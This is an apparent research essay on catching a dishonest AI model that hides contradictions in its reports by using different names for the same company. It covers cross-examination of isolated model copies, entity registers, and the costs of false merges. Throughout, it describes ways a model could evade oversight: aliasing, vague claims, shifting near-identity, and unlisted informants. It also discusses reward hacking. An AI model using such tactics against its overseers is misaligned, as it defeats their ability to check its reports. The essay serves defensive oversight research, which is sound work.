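The iceberg debater used one expression for two things, whereas a model hiding the contradiction about Larkfield Components would use two names for one company. Barnes and colleagues don't discuss this case. Nobody seems to have tested cross-examination on it, so the reasons for expecting cross-examination to help are theoretical.

The model would be in much the same position as the iceberg debater. Suppose statement (1) is that Larkfield Components passed its safety inspection in March, and statement (2) is that the Leeds valve supplier has never had an inspection. If the model answers an identity question by saying the two names refer to the same company, it has contradicted itself. If it says they refer to different companies, the overseer can check that answer against the firm's accounts.

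The overseer often doesn't need to mention either name. It can take a copy of the model from the point where it wrote each statement and ask each copy the same question, such as "Has vendor 4471 ever had a safety inspection?"

| Copy that wrote (1) | Copy that wrote (2) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The copies contradict each other about vendor 4471 |
| Yes | Yes | Statement (2) can stand only if the Leeds supplier is not vendor 4471 |
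| No | No | Statement (1) can stand only if Larkfield is not vendor 4471 |
| Either copy won't answer | | The overseer shouldn't rely on that copy's statement |

In the first row, the checker finds the contradiction by comparing a yes and a no to the same question, so it doesn't have to link any names. The overseer chose the name, so it already knows that both answers are about vendor 4471, much as Fluri and colleagues knew which of their rotated chessboards belonged together. The model now has to do the linking, which makes sense because it has read the documents and may be able to link aliases that the checker can't.

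When both copies agree, the overseer has to ask a second question about identity, and would have to check a firm denial against other evidence. But the model has much less freedom than in its own report, where it could choose whichever name kept two statements from being linked. Under cross-examination, it has to take a position on a name that somebody else picked.

An overseer who doesn't suspect that the Leeds supplier is vendor 4471 might not think to ask. Barnes and colleagues' debates can get round this because the questions come from an opponent that is a copy of the same system and has a reason to expose the alias. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater therefore knows whatever the other knows. A reader of the write-up objected that two copies with different tasks might spend their effort on different things. Someone replied that the debaters could share a single model's internal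 activity as well as its weights, but called this one of many uncertain details.

The overseer should also control what each copy can read. If the copy that wrote statement (2) can still read statement (1), it can adjust its answer to fit, so the overseer should remove the model's earlier claims from the copy's context but leave the firm's documents. It should include only documents the model had opened by the time it wrote the statement, since the model may have learned only later that the two names refer to the same thing.

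Free-text answers can bring the linking problem back. In a discussion of the version with partners, one reader pointed out that if one person answers "dog" and the other "canine", somebody has to decide whether they disagree. Yes-or-no questions avoid this, but a debater could then answer "yes" every time. Another suggestion was to reverse some questions at random. For Larkfield, half the copies would be asked whether vendor 4471 has ever had an inspection, and the other half whether it has never had one, so a model that always said yes would contradict itself.

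The reader who preferred yes-or-no questions also warned that a questioner could ask one so obscure that two honest copies of the model would probably answer differently. An example is "Is Larkfield the same company it was before the merger?", which could produce different answers even if the model has been open about which supplier it means. Vendor numbers are useful partly because they leave less room for such questions.

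### Where the authors expected trouble

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they gave no success rates. They also thought a dishonest strategy might still defeat it, probably by combining evasion and inconsistency. They were optimistic because a debater has to say something specific to make any argument, and cross-examination can hold the debater to that statement.

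They also worried about training. To avoid contradicting itself, the dishonest debater needs all its copies to give the same answer. It also needs its opponent not to predict that answer, but the opponent is another copy of the same system. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose if they play different moves. If teammates can reliably predict each other, so can their opponents. If they choose uniformly at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies are in play, someone would do better by switching. Training might therefore keep moving from one strategy to another and never settle on honesty.

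Another concern was the instruction to assume that one debater is perfectly honest. Early in training, both debaters may be fairly dishonest, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives neither much reason to become slightly more honest. A reader suggested that the less dishonest debater would still have an advantage, because its opponent would probably be caught in a lie first. That seems plausible, provided judges don't start punishing harmless slips.

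Barnes and colleagues weren't sure how a judge should interpret an objection that a debater concedes or never raises. They told judges to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded. But a dishonest debater with only a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better chance than that, and an honest opponent might concede a weak one to avoid the risk of arguing about it. Dishonest debaters might also use questions to waste time or force a draw. Long arguments that neither debater fully understands remained an unsolved problem.

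*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) later identified a theoretical limitation that applies even when cross-examination produces the right verdict. It studies a debate in which one side reports a probability for each step of a computation. The judge rejects a disputed report only if it is wrong by more than a certain margin, so a debater can bias its reports slightly and still win. Each small bias can carry a little information about an unrelated matter, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner look for discrepancies that persist over a series of rounds, which gives the judge more work. An overseer could similarly look for naming choices that persist across reports, since an odd name for Larkfield means little in one report but might mean more if it recurs in 50.

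### What recent debate experiments leave untested

No debate experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let AI debaters question earlier or separate copies of each other. The UK's AI Security Institute still lists cross-examination among the debate protocols it would like theorists to study. It also calls for more experiments with people, citing the old finding that debaters could win with ambiguous language.

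In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judge could question the debaters. Questions help with vague statements, but a debater has seen the whole debate by the time it answers, so it can still choose a convenient meaning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead dealt with ambiguity by giving the debaters fixed statements to defend. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.61% after it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall could have been due to chance.

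Other experiments, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), use a simpler arrangement in which one model proposes a solution and another criticises it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that judges did just as well with only the solution and the critic's opening speech as they did with further rebuttals. This result doesn't necessarily apply to cross-examination, which is supposed to help because the answers come from copies that haven't read everything that came before. The debaters in that experiment had read it all before writing their rebuttals, and they weren't adversaries.

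Debate without cross-examination can still be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained models on maths problems using scores from an AI judge. A single model trained directly on those scores kept scoring higher, while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training through debate reduced this effect. Maths problems have fairly fixed notation, though, so the result provides little evidence about debaters who can choose what to call things.

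### Follow-up questions outside debate

The closest practical evidence comes from programs that question a model about its own answers. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes a model's answer and explanation, writes yes-or-no follow-up questions, and works out how the model should reply if it is consistent.

In one of their examples, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, then names the Sikh guest. The program breaks the question and explanation into triples of subject, verb and object, such as "Jewish person – was – donating items" and "donating items – is – giving items". It then turns triples that fit together into a question, in this case whether the Jewish guest's donation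 counts as giving. A consistent model should answer yes.

Villa and colleagues had people rate questions generated from 20 starting questions. A question got full marks if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. The best version of their program got full marks on 18 of 40 questions (45.0%), compared with 23 of 60 (38.3%) for the best version that relied on a language model alone. With so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

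Software can automatically detect cases where the program failed to produce a usable question or expected answer. The comparison looks better with those cases left out, at 18 of 28 and 23 of 56. But Villa and colleagues chose the best of several versions using the same 20 starting questions, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. They also rated the questions rather than counting the contradictions the answers revealed.

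The program's preferred pattern requires the object of one triple to be the subject of another. "Donating items" appears in both triples above, so the program can connect them. If one triple mentioned "Larkfield Components" and the next mentioned "the Leeds valve supplier", the pattern would connect them only if the extraction step had already given both the same name. A questioner that looks for contradictions in the model's own wording can therefore miss the same aliases that a contradiction checker misses. It does better if it starts with a list of companies and asks about each one.

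Zhyrko and colleagues show how much it matters whether a model answers related questions separately. Their test uses employment claims, which a worker must bring before a legal deadline. They asked models six questions about each case: when the worker brought the claim, what the deadline was, what the last date for bringing it in time was, whether it was in time, how many days late it was, and whether the worker had complied with the time limit.

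The answers have to fit together whatever the facts of the case. If p is the date of the claim, d the deadline, ℓ the last date on which the claim would have been in time and δ the number of days late, then

ℓ = d and δ = p − d.

The claim is in time, and the worker complied, exactly when δ is zero or less. The model answered the six questions in separate, fresh conversations in one version of the test and all together in the other.

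| Model | Questions asked | Cases with a contradiction | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | Separately | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| gpt-5.4 | Together | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| gemma4:e4b | Separately | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| gemma4:e4b | Together | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| llama3.1:8b | Separately | 4 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| llama3.1:8b | Together | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Some totals are below seven because the software couldn't read every answer. With only seven cases, gpt-5.4's drop from five correct verdicts to four means little by itself. But when it answered all six questions together, its contradictions disappeared and its verdicts didn't improve. An overseer who asked the questions that way would have found no contradictions, even though the model was wrong in three of the seven cases.

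The rule ℓ = d is a small test of aliases. "The deadline" and "the last date on which the claim would have been in time" describe the same date, so a model that gives different dates for them contradicts itself. All of gpt-5.4's contradictions involved either this rule or the subtraction. A checker could spot them only because Zhyrko and colleagues had written down beforehand that the two descriptions refer to the same date.

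None of these models had any reason to mislead anyone. If gpt-5.4 had been debating before a judge who treated every contradiction as a lie, it could have lost four of seven debates because its calculations were unreliable. The content of the contradictions helps to distinguish lies from calculation errors. When gpt-5.4 answered separately, its verdict always agreed with its own count of days late, and only the dates and the arithmetic varied. A model telling each questioner what they wanted to hear would be more likely to change the verdict.

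## How could a protocol give every entity one identifier?

Unlike a computation, purchasing records have no built-in numbering. An overseer can add it with an entity register, which gives each entity one identifier and lists the names that belong to it.

*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces a similar proposal to 1946, when Dunn suggested using birth certificate numbers and a central index to link every official record about a person. Dunn saw this as an organisational problem. But records often have no number in common, so someone has to work out from imperfect information which ones refer to the same entity. Researchers call this task entity resolution, and its methods provide most of what an overseer would need.

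### Seven steps

An overseer could build and use the register as follows:

1. Collect every expression in the model's answers that refers to a particular thing. Keep the statement it appears in and a list of the documents the model had opened by then.
2. Propose possible matches, using the names themselves, attributes such as town and product, and the firm's own records.
3. Put identity questions about the proposed matches to isolated copies of the model, mixed with questions about things that are certainly different.
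4. Group the names that the evidence links and give each group an identifier. A name that matches nothing gets an identifier of its own.
5. Replace each name with its identifier in a working copy of the statements, and keep the original wording alongside.
6. Run the contradiction checker again on the working copy.
7. Show the model any merge that produced a contradiction and let it contest the merge with evidence. If the evidence holds up, split the group and repeat step 6.

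This procedure combines known parts, but nobody appears to have tested the whole. Unlike in ordinary entity resolution, an overseer has to preserve conflicts between an entity's records, because the check is meant to find them. Binette and Steorts describe canonicalization as building a single representative record for each entity, which includes settling those conflicts. If software merged everything about Larkfield Components and kept only the latest inspection status, the contradiction would disappear.

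### Three possible answers about Larkfield

In the purchasing review, step 1 finds the names "Larkfield Components" and "the Leeds valve supplier". Larkfield is vendor 4471 in the accounts, and an order confirmation for valves from vendor 4471 has a Leeds address, so step 2 proposes a match. The overseer then asks isolated copies of the model whether the two names refer to the same company.

If the copies say yes, both names become "vendor 4471" and the checker reports a contradiction.

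If the copies say no, the overseer can check that answer against the firm's records, which show how many valve suppliers it has in Leeds and which bank account received the payments. If there are two companies, the original statements are compatible. If there is only one, the model has given a false answer as well as a contradictory report, though it may have done so by mistake.

"Don't know" may be an honest answer, but it means that the report was stated too strongly. If Larkfield passed an inspection and the Leeds supplier never had one, they must be two companies. A model that can't tell whether they are two companies therefore had no basis for stating both claims with certainty, and should qualify at least one. After giving this answer, the model also can't rely on the two being distinct, for example by defending the report on the grounds that it always meant two companies, unless it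 has since found new evidence.

Suppose the model successfully challenges a grouping in step 7 by showing that vendor 4471 is an old account that two companies share. The overseer then splits the group everywhere in the review, including where the model added the two companies' payments together. This prevents the model from treating the companies as separate for inspections but combining them for discounts.

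### Proposing matches

For step 2, an overseer whose firm already has a list of suppliers can use entity linking, which matches an expression in a text to an entry in an existing collection of facts, or knowledge base. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) describes several kinds of evidence for choosing the right entry. One is how often people use a name for a particular entity. For example, "Donald" could mean Donald Trump but more often means Donald Duck. Another is the surrounding text. If "Hurricane" appears near the word "played", it probably means Bob Dylan's song rather than the cocktail. Other names in the passage also help, so a mention of "Sara", another Dylan song, makes it more likely that "Hurricane" means the song.

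How often people use a name is a poor guide to which entity it refers to. An overseer relying on frequency would tend to link "the valve supplier" to whichever valve company the firm mentions most, and could file a small supplier's statements under a large supplier's number. The firm's records of towns, orders and payments are more useful.

Some expressions won't match any entry in the knowledge base. Weikum and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Peter Udo", "the sax player" and "the Nigerian saxophonist". Even if he has no entry, software can group the three expressions and propose a new entry for him. An overseer should do the same with an unlisted supplier, because a checker can find contradictions about a company without knowing which company it is.

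When two sets of records have no identifier in common, the standard approach is probabilistic record matching, which Fellegi and Sunter set out in 1969. As Binette and Steorts explain, it compares two records field by field and describes the result as a pattern γ, such as "same town, different phone number". Let m(γ) be the probability of that pattern if the records belong to the same entity, and u(γ) its probability if they don't. The weight of the evidence is

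W(γ) = log m(γ) − log u(γ).

Pairs that score above an upper threshold become links, and pairs that score below a lower threshold don't. Pairs in between are possible links, which a person reviews.

An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose the review contains 200 names, which form 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs, and 30 of those pairs are true matches. Before looking at any evidence, the odds that a given pair matches are about 1 to 662. Each agreement between the records multiplies the odds by m/u:

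| The records agree on | Probability if same company (m) | Probability if different (u) | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.03 | 30 |
| Bank account | 0.90 | 0.001 | 900 |

Agreement on town and product raises the odds to 570 to 662, a probability of 46%, which makes the pair a possible link. If the bank account also agrees, the probability rises to 99.9%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields are independent once it is known whether the companies are the same. If Leeds has many valve makers, town and product provide some of the same evidence, so 46% is too high.

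Ordinary matching would also count the difference between the names as evidence against a match. An overseer who suspects evasion should give this difference little weight, because the model chose the names but not the bank account in the firm's records.

### Automated debates about matches

*Debate to Align* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches entries about the same thing across two databases, such as a French one and an English one. For each entry, a search first ranks the candidate matches by similarity. If the top two scores are close, the entry goes to a short debate between language models, in which one argues for a match, another argues against it and a referee ranks the candidates again.

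Cases that remain in doubt go to a longer debate of up to three rounds. Four specialist agents compare the entities' names, types, attributes and related entries. A fifth looks for weaknesses in their conclusions, and a judge combines the scores. One of the four specialists, the alias agent, receives only the names. It considers translations, abbreviations, former names and nicknames, and must abstain if the names alone aren't enough to decide.

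Wang and colleagues tested the system on 11 datasets. On the French–English one they also removed parts of it to see how much each contributed:

| Version | Right entry ranked first |
|---|---|
| Full system | 99.6% |
| Without the alias agent | 99.2% |
| One language model in place of the debate | 98.1% |
| No debate, only the search | 97.6% |
| Only the search, without its special training | 85.9% |

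Removing the alias agent made a difference of about 42 entries out of 10,500, and removing any of the other specialists had a similar effect. Training the search mattered much more than the debate did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the debate can't recover a match that the search left out of the candidates.

In one of their examples, as in the Larkfield problem, the two names have nothing in common. One database lists a television series as "Zijin Jing Lei", and the other calls it "The Life and Times of a Sentinel". The search ranked three other series above the correct one, and a single language model chose one of those three. In the debate, the attribute agent found that the episodes matched, and the judge picked the right series.

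These results provide little evidence about false merges, because the score covers only entries that have a counterpart in the other database. The system has to pick the matching entry and gets no credit for identifying entries that have no match, but an overseer's files will contain many suppliers that appear under only one name.

*CORE-KG* uses text closer to what an overseer would read. It had Llama 3.3 give each entity in 20 human smuggling cases a single name, before a second step turned the text into a map of people, places and events. The model handled one type of entity at a time, starting with people and then places, on the theory that handling every type at once would divide its attention. It correctly treated "relatives", "relatives of the aliens" and "family members" as one group of people, but missed the link between "border" and "United States-Mexican border".

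Duplicates fell from 30.38% of the points on the map to 20.27%. The researchers also improved the instructions for the second step at the same time, which may explain some of the drop. The true share of duplicates was probably higher in both cases, because the researchers looked for them with software that grouped names with similar spellings, then had an expert remove the wrong groupings. The software would have been unlikely to group aliases with very different spellings, such as "A.Y." and "the driver", which are the kind that matter most here.

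### Grouping names by transitivity

If A is B and B is C, then A is C, so some links follow from others. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this transitivity reduces the number of questions. Ten names for one company form 45 pairs, but nine well-chosen links can connect them all.

Transitivity also recovers missed links. Suppose a company has three names and the software finds each link between them with independent probability r. It can connect two of the names directly or, failing that, through the third:

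r + (1 − r)r².

If r is 0.5 and there are three names, any two of them are connected with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The probability rises to 0.75 with four names and about 0.85 with five, because each extra name gives the checker more ways to connect the others. But the links are unlikely to be independent. If nothing in the files describes Larkfield as a Leeds valve supplier, that description will be as hard to link to "vendor 4471" as to "Larkfield Components", and the third name won't help connect them.

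Asking the questions that transitivity makes unnecessary can still reveal errors. If the copies match A with B and B with C but reject a match between A and C, at least one answer is wrong. *TransClean* (2025) uses such inconsistencies to find false matches and gradually remove them, and it works best when the underlying matcher is already fairly good.

Transitivity spreads false links too. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. A third record has the name but no address or phone number. A matcher links it to both restaurants because nothing in it conflicts with either, and transitivity then merges the two restaurants into one entity. In the purchasing review, "the valve supplier" could likewise link Larkfield to a valve maker in Sheffield.

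In experiments by Pavani and colleagues, grouping by transitivity raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 on a collection of academic citations. On a benchmark of five million records, it lowered F1 from 0.667 to 0.002 as false links chained unrelated records together. They suggest that transitivity is safe when precision is above 0.9, but on their place-name dataset, F1 fell from 0.889 to 0.771 even though precision was 0.994 before grouping.

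The remedy is to check each merge before accepting it. The software selects up to three typical records from each group and compares each record selected from one group with each selected from the other. A single clear conflict blocks the merge. With this check, F1 stayed at 0.667 on the five million records and rose to 0.972 for place names, while nearly all of the gain on citations remained.

The size of a group can also affect the matcher's judgement. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked language models whether a new record belonged to a company, and varied only how many of the company's verified records they showed. The data came from French public contracts, and official registration numbers determined the correct answers. When six open models saw 16 records instead of one, they wrongly accepted look-alike companies more often, with increases of between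 13.5 and 32.3 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 5, false matches rose from 0.5% to 24.5%, but correct matches also rose, from 11% to 71%, so the model had been much too cautious with one record. But the open models mostly became more willing to accept a match, and only slightly better at telling the companies apart.

One wrong record in a group also made the model more likely to accept another. Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a record from another company, then asked Qwen2.5-32B whether a second record from that other company belonged in the group. It accepted 55.1% of these second records, compared with 30.8% when all four records were correct. Checking the groups again afterwards hardly helped. They succeeded with a stricter threshold, which they chose using examples with known answers and applied before a record joined a group.

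Group size made no such difference in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a full street address usually identified the company by itself. An overseer whose register includes bank accounts or registration numbers should therefore have less trouble than one with only names and towns.

### What false merges cost

In the earlier example, 30 of the 19,900 pairs are true matches. If the software finds 90% of them, it makes 27 correct links. If it also wrongly links 1% of the other 19,870 pairs, it makes about 199 false ones. Only 27 of the 226 proposed links, or about 12%, are then correct.

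| Share of different pairs wrongly linked | False links | Share of all links that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 199 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 58% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 93% |

The problem gets worse as the file grows, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of true matches. Doubling the file to 400 names and 60 true matches roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so an error rate of 1% leaves only about 6% of the links correct.

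Grouping names by transitivity would then make the errors much worse. If the 199 false links were scattered at random, they alone would join about 160 of the 200 names into one "company". Real errors tend to fall among similar names, so the groups would probably be smaller. But *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution* (2015) reports an extreme case in which a matcher that scored near-perfectly on a smaller test merged an entire dataset into one entity as the dataset grew.

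Each false merge can create false contradictions, since two companies usually differ in many ways. Suppose 20% of correct merges reveal a real contradiction and 60% of false merges create a false one. At the 1% error rate, the checker would report about 5 real contradictions and 119 false ones, so about 4% of its reports would be right. At a 0.01% error rate, about 82% would be right.

An overseer who treated every report as evidence of lying would mostly be accusing an honest model. A dishonest model would benefit because its real contradictions would be hard to find among the false ones.

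### Thresholds, provisional links and human review

The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Binette and Steorts describe Tepping's 1968 proposal to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a false merge has a loss of 5, a missed link has a loss of 10, and asking a person, who always answers correctly, has a loss of 1. If p is the probability that two names match, linking them without review has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), and leaving them apart has an expected loss of 10p. The overseer should link them automatically when p is above 0.8, leave them apart when it is below 0.1, and ask a person in between. The Larkfield pair, at 46% without the bank account, would go to a person.

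An overseer who is more worried about evasion can set a higher penalty for missed links. A penalty of 50 units reduces the lower threshold from 10% to 2%, so more pairs go to a person, but the software doesn't make any more merges by itself.

Sometimes even a person can't tell whether two records refer to the same entity. Binette and Steorts give an example from records of deaths in El Salvador's civil war. One record lists Julian Andres Ramos Rojas, and another lists "Jiliam Rmaos" with the same date and municipality. The second name is probably a scanning error, but the records could also describe a father and son.

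A provisional link is useful in such cases. In *LGM*, Lei, Zou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate proposed relations between concepts, including aliases, as valid, invalid or unknown, and the system provisionally accepts the unknown ones. In a small test, the researchers replaced familiar words such as "tree" with invented ones to stop the model from answering from memory, and accuracy reached 95%.

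Accepting unknown links outright would be risky for an overseer, for the reasons above. It is safer to run the comparison with and without the link, and report that if the Leeds valve supplier is vendor 4471, the statements contradict each other. Provisional links that don't change the result can wait. Those that would create a contradiction should go to a reviewer, who should ideally judge from the records whether the names refer to the same entity before seeing which statements the link affects.

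Strict rules can prevent some false merges. Pavani and colleagues' system does not link two records if an identifying field, such as a phone number, clearly differs. On a set of restaurant records, adding these vetoes raised purity, a measure of how far each group contains only one entity, from 53.1% to 84.4%. An overseer should base vetoes on the firm's records, not on details in the model's answers. Otherwise the model could prevent a correct merge by giving the Leeds supplier the wrong phone number. Vetoes can also keep records of the same company apart when it has two phone numbers, which is another reason to let a person overrule them.

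### A test with planted aliases and look-alikes

Researchers could test the whole procedure on files in which they control the names. They would start with a large set of supplier records and a complete answer key, then give some suppliers extra names, using spelling variants, former names, vendor numbers and descriptions such as "the Leeds valve supplier". They would also add look-alikes, different companies with similar names, towns or products. Han and colleagues found theirs by searching for the most similar names with different registration numbers, and the same method would work here.

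The researchers would then plant contradictions, half under a single name and half across two names. For the look-alikes, they would plant pairs of statements that are both true but would conflict if the two companies were the same. They would first run an ordinary contradiction checker on all the statements without the register. They would repeat the test with the register but no identity questions, then with the full procedure, and finally with a perfect register taken from the answer key. The last run would show how many contradictions the checker misses for reasons unrelated to names.

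The test files need to be large. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) evaluates an algorithm on samples of the people in a database. Only 52% of the algorithm's links were correct across the whole database, but the estimates from the samples were usually nearly 100% and never below 80%, because the samples left out most of the similar people whom the algorithm confused with one another. A test with 20 suppliers could make a poor procedure look excellent for the same reason.

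These are the main things to measure:

| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Share of planted aliases linked, by kind of name | Shows which names the procedure misses |
| Share of look-alikes merged | Catches a procedure that links too readily |
| Contradictions found across two names, compared with those found under one | Shows how much protection a change of name still gives |
| Share of reported contradictions that are real | Shows whether an overseer could act on the reports |
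| Correct and incorrect merges that the model overturns | Shows whether step 7 corrects errors or offers a way out |
| Identity questions and minutes of human review | Shows whether the procedure is affordable |

Researchers should count pairs of names rather than contradictions, since several contradictions can depend on the link between one pair. They would need about 80 separate pairs under each condition to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between detection rates of 60% and 80%. Comparing the conditions on the same pairs could reduce that number.

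Researchers could first test the procedure on statements they write themselves, to see whether it works on ordinary aliases. A second round should use a model that earns more reward when its contradictions go unnoticed, because aliases that people plant may be easier to link than those a model learns to use. The researchers should set every threshold before the second round. If detection then falls sharply for contradictions between statements that use different names for the same entity, but not for those that use the same name, the model has probably found names the procedure can't link.

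## What can still escape once names are fixed?

With a perfect register, every statement about Larkfield Components would carry the number 4471, and unlinked names would never cause the checker to miss a contradiction. The checker would still miss some contradictions for other reasons, and the shared number would cause some false alarms.

### One number for several things

Suppose Larkfield merges with another valve maker in June and keeps its vendor number. "Vendor 4471 passed its safety inspection" may be true of the company in March, and "vendor 4471 has never had an inspection" may be true of the merged company. The checker would report a contradiction. An honest model would have to explain that the company had changed, and a dishonest model could use the same explanation for a real contradiction.

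Linguists call this relation near-identity. Recasens, Hovy and Martí (2010), in *A Typology of Near-Identity Relations for Coreference (NIDENT)*, argue that two expressions can refer to things that share most of their important characteristics but differ in at least one crucial respect. They describe 15 types in four families, all of which have counterparts in a purchasing file:

| Family | An example from the typology | A counterpart in the Larkfield files |
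|---|---|---|
| Different aspects of one thing | *Gone with the Wind* as a book and as a film | Larkfield as a legal company and as a factory building |
| Part and whole | President Clinton and the US government | A subsidiary and its group |
| Specific and general | One character in a novel and the novelist's characters | One valve and the whole product range |
| Another time or place | "The old Postville" and the town today | A company before and after a merger, or a draft contract and the final text |

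One of their examples shows how a single identifier creates a false contradiction. A news text reports that a campaign is circulating a fake photo of Barack Obama in Muslim clothes, and that he never wore such clothes. If software treats the man in the photo and the real man as one entity, it will record both that Obama never wore Muslim clothes and that he wears the sari-like clothing in the photo.

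Most linking software cannot represent these cases. Only three of the 12 datasets in the survey by Zhukova and colleagues record near-identity, so a program trained on the others learns that two expressions either co-refer or don't.

People find the distinctions hard too. Recasens and colleagues had six annotators classify pairs of expressions and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the last of three rounds, agreement was 0.58 overall, 0.70 for differences in time, 0.48 for different aspects of an organisation, and about zero for part and whole. That round had only 43 pairs, so the figures for single types are rough, but they suggest that an overseer will find it easier to record when a statement applies than which part of a company it concerns.

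Asking reviewers to flag near-identity doesn't work well, because they often don't notice it. *Annotating Near-Identity from Coreference Disagreements* (Recasens, Martí and Orasan, 2012) reports that annotators explicitly marked only 2 to 6% of relations as near-identical. When five annotators instead chose only between co-reference and no co-reference, their disagreements implied that 12 to 16% of relations were near-identical. An overseer could likewise give each doubtful pair in the register to several reviewers separately and treat a split vote as a sign that one identifier is too coarse.

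The obvious fix is to split the entry, but it's hard to know where to stop. For *Diverse Word Choices, Same Reference*, Zhukova, Hamborg and colleagues (2026) relabelled a collection of political news in which the entry "USA" had included the White House, the CIA director and the economic adviser Larry Kudlow. They split it into the country and three named people, and the number of entries in the part of the collection they analysed tripled. The new "USA" entry still contains both the Senate and the White House. That may be fine for studying news coverage, but a contradiction checker using these labels would treat a dispute between the two as the country contradicting itself.

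A better scheme keeps one identifier per company and records the time, part and role in separate fields. A statement would then be about vendor 4471, with the Leeds factory in the part field and March in the time field. The checker also needs rules for what carries over between a part and the whole. If the Leeds factory has been inspected, then so has the company, in the sense that at least one of its sites has. But a pass at Leeds doesn't mean the company's other factories would pass.

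Giving each combination of factory and period its own identifier would recreate the original problem. Three factories and two periods make six identifiers, and if 12 statements are spread evenly over them, the checker compares only 6 of the 66 possible pairs, the same as with six unlinked names. The checker should therefore compare everything filed under 4471 and use the factory and period fields only to decide which conflicts are real. If a statement is missing one of these fields, an isolated copy of the model should fill it in before seeing the conflicting statement. Otherwise the model can always say that it meant a different factory.

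Writers can also play a difference up or down to suit their purpose. *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature* (2019) discusses whether London in 1922 is the same entity as London in 1599. Its scheme has annotators look at whether a text minimises or emphasises the differences, without trying to settle the question. A model that treats the merger as a formality when discussing Larkfield's good record, and as a fresh start when discussing its missing inspection, should be asked whether Larkfield is the same entity before and after the merger. Finer records should help with all of these cases, but nobody appears to have measured how many false contradictions they remove or how many real ones they let through.

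### Statements with nothing definite in them

The statement "Larkfield's safety record is broadly satisfactory" is compatible with almost any facts, including that Larkfield has never been inspected, and replacing "Larkfield" with "vendor 4471" doesn't make it less vague. The overseer has to ask for something more precise, such as a probability. If one copy of the model gives a 90% chance that vendor 4471 meets the safety rules and another gives a 40% chance that it doesn't, the probabilities sum to 1.3 instead of 1, which Fluri and colleagues would count as a strong violation.

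Probabilities need careful scoring, though. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported further work on the debates with human experts. They give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true, which a dishonest debater puts at 99.99%. A judge who simply prefers whichever figure turned out closer will side with the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by giving their real probability. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater's average advantage is

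0.98 ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 0.086.

The model gains a little from the exaggeration in most cases and loses heavily in the other 2%. If the model refuses to give a figure, the overseer shouldn't rely on the statement.

Another difficulty arises when the overseer knows of something only because the model mentioned it. Suppose the model writes that "a contact at the regulator" confirmed Larkfield's inspection, and later that "a retired inspector" denied there had been one. No record lists either person. Recasens and colleagues point out that expressions in a text refer to things in the minds of the people using them, and that these things often exist in the outside world but don't have to.

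The register can still give each informant an identifier, as it would for an unlisted supplier. This stops the model from changing an informant's description unnoticed, but if the model presents the contact and the inspector as different people, the overseer has nothing to check that against. An identifier also doesn't show that either person exists.

The overseer could check the number of informants by asking isolated copies how many people the model heard from about the inspection. If they answer two, but the model's reports describe three informants who must all be different people, then something the model said is false, regardless of which names refer to the same person. The overseer should also ask for the email or call log behind each informant, because without one, the informant's statement is no better evidence than the model's own word.

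### What the auditor thinks

Replacing names can go wrong when a statement reports what somebody believes. "The auditor thinks Larkfield is safe" and "the auditor doubts that the Leeds valve supplier is safe" can both be true if the auditor doesn't know that they are one company, just as Lois Lane can think differently of Superman and Clark Kent. If a is Larkfield and b is the Leeds supplier, then from

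Believes(auditor, Safe(a)) and a = b

it doesn't follow that

Believes(auditor, Safe(b)).

Because the procedure in the previous section replaces names everywhere, it would make an auditor appear to both believe and doubt that vendor 4471 is safe, and the checker would attribute the contradiction to the model. Better naming makes this problem worse unless the software leaves the wording inside belief reports unchanged. The same applies to reports of what people fear, promise or look for. The software can still replace the auditor's name, which is outside the reported belief. It can also replace the vendor's name if the auditor's own notes show that the auditor knew the vendor by both names.

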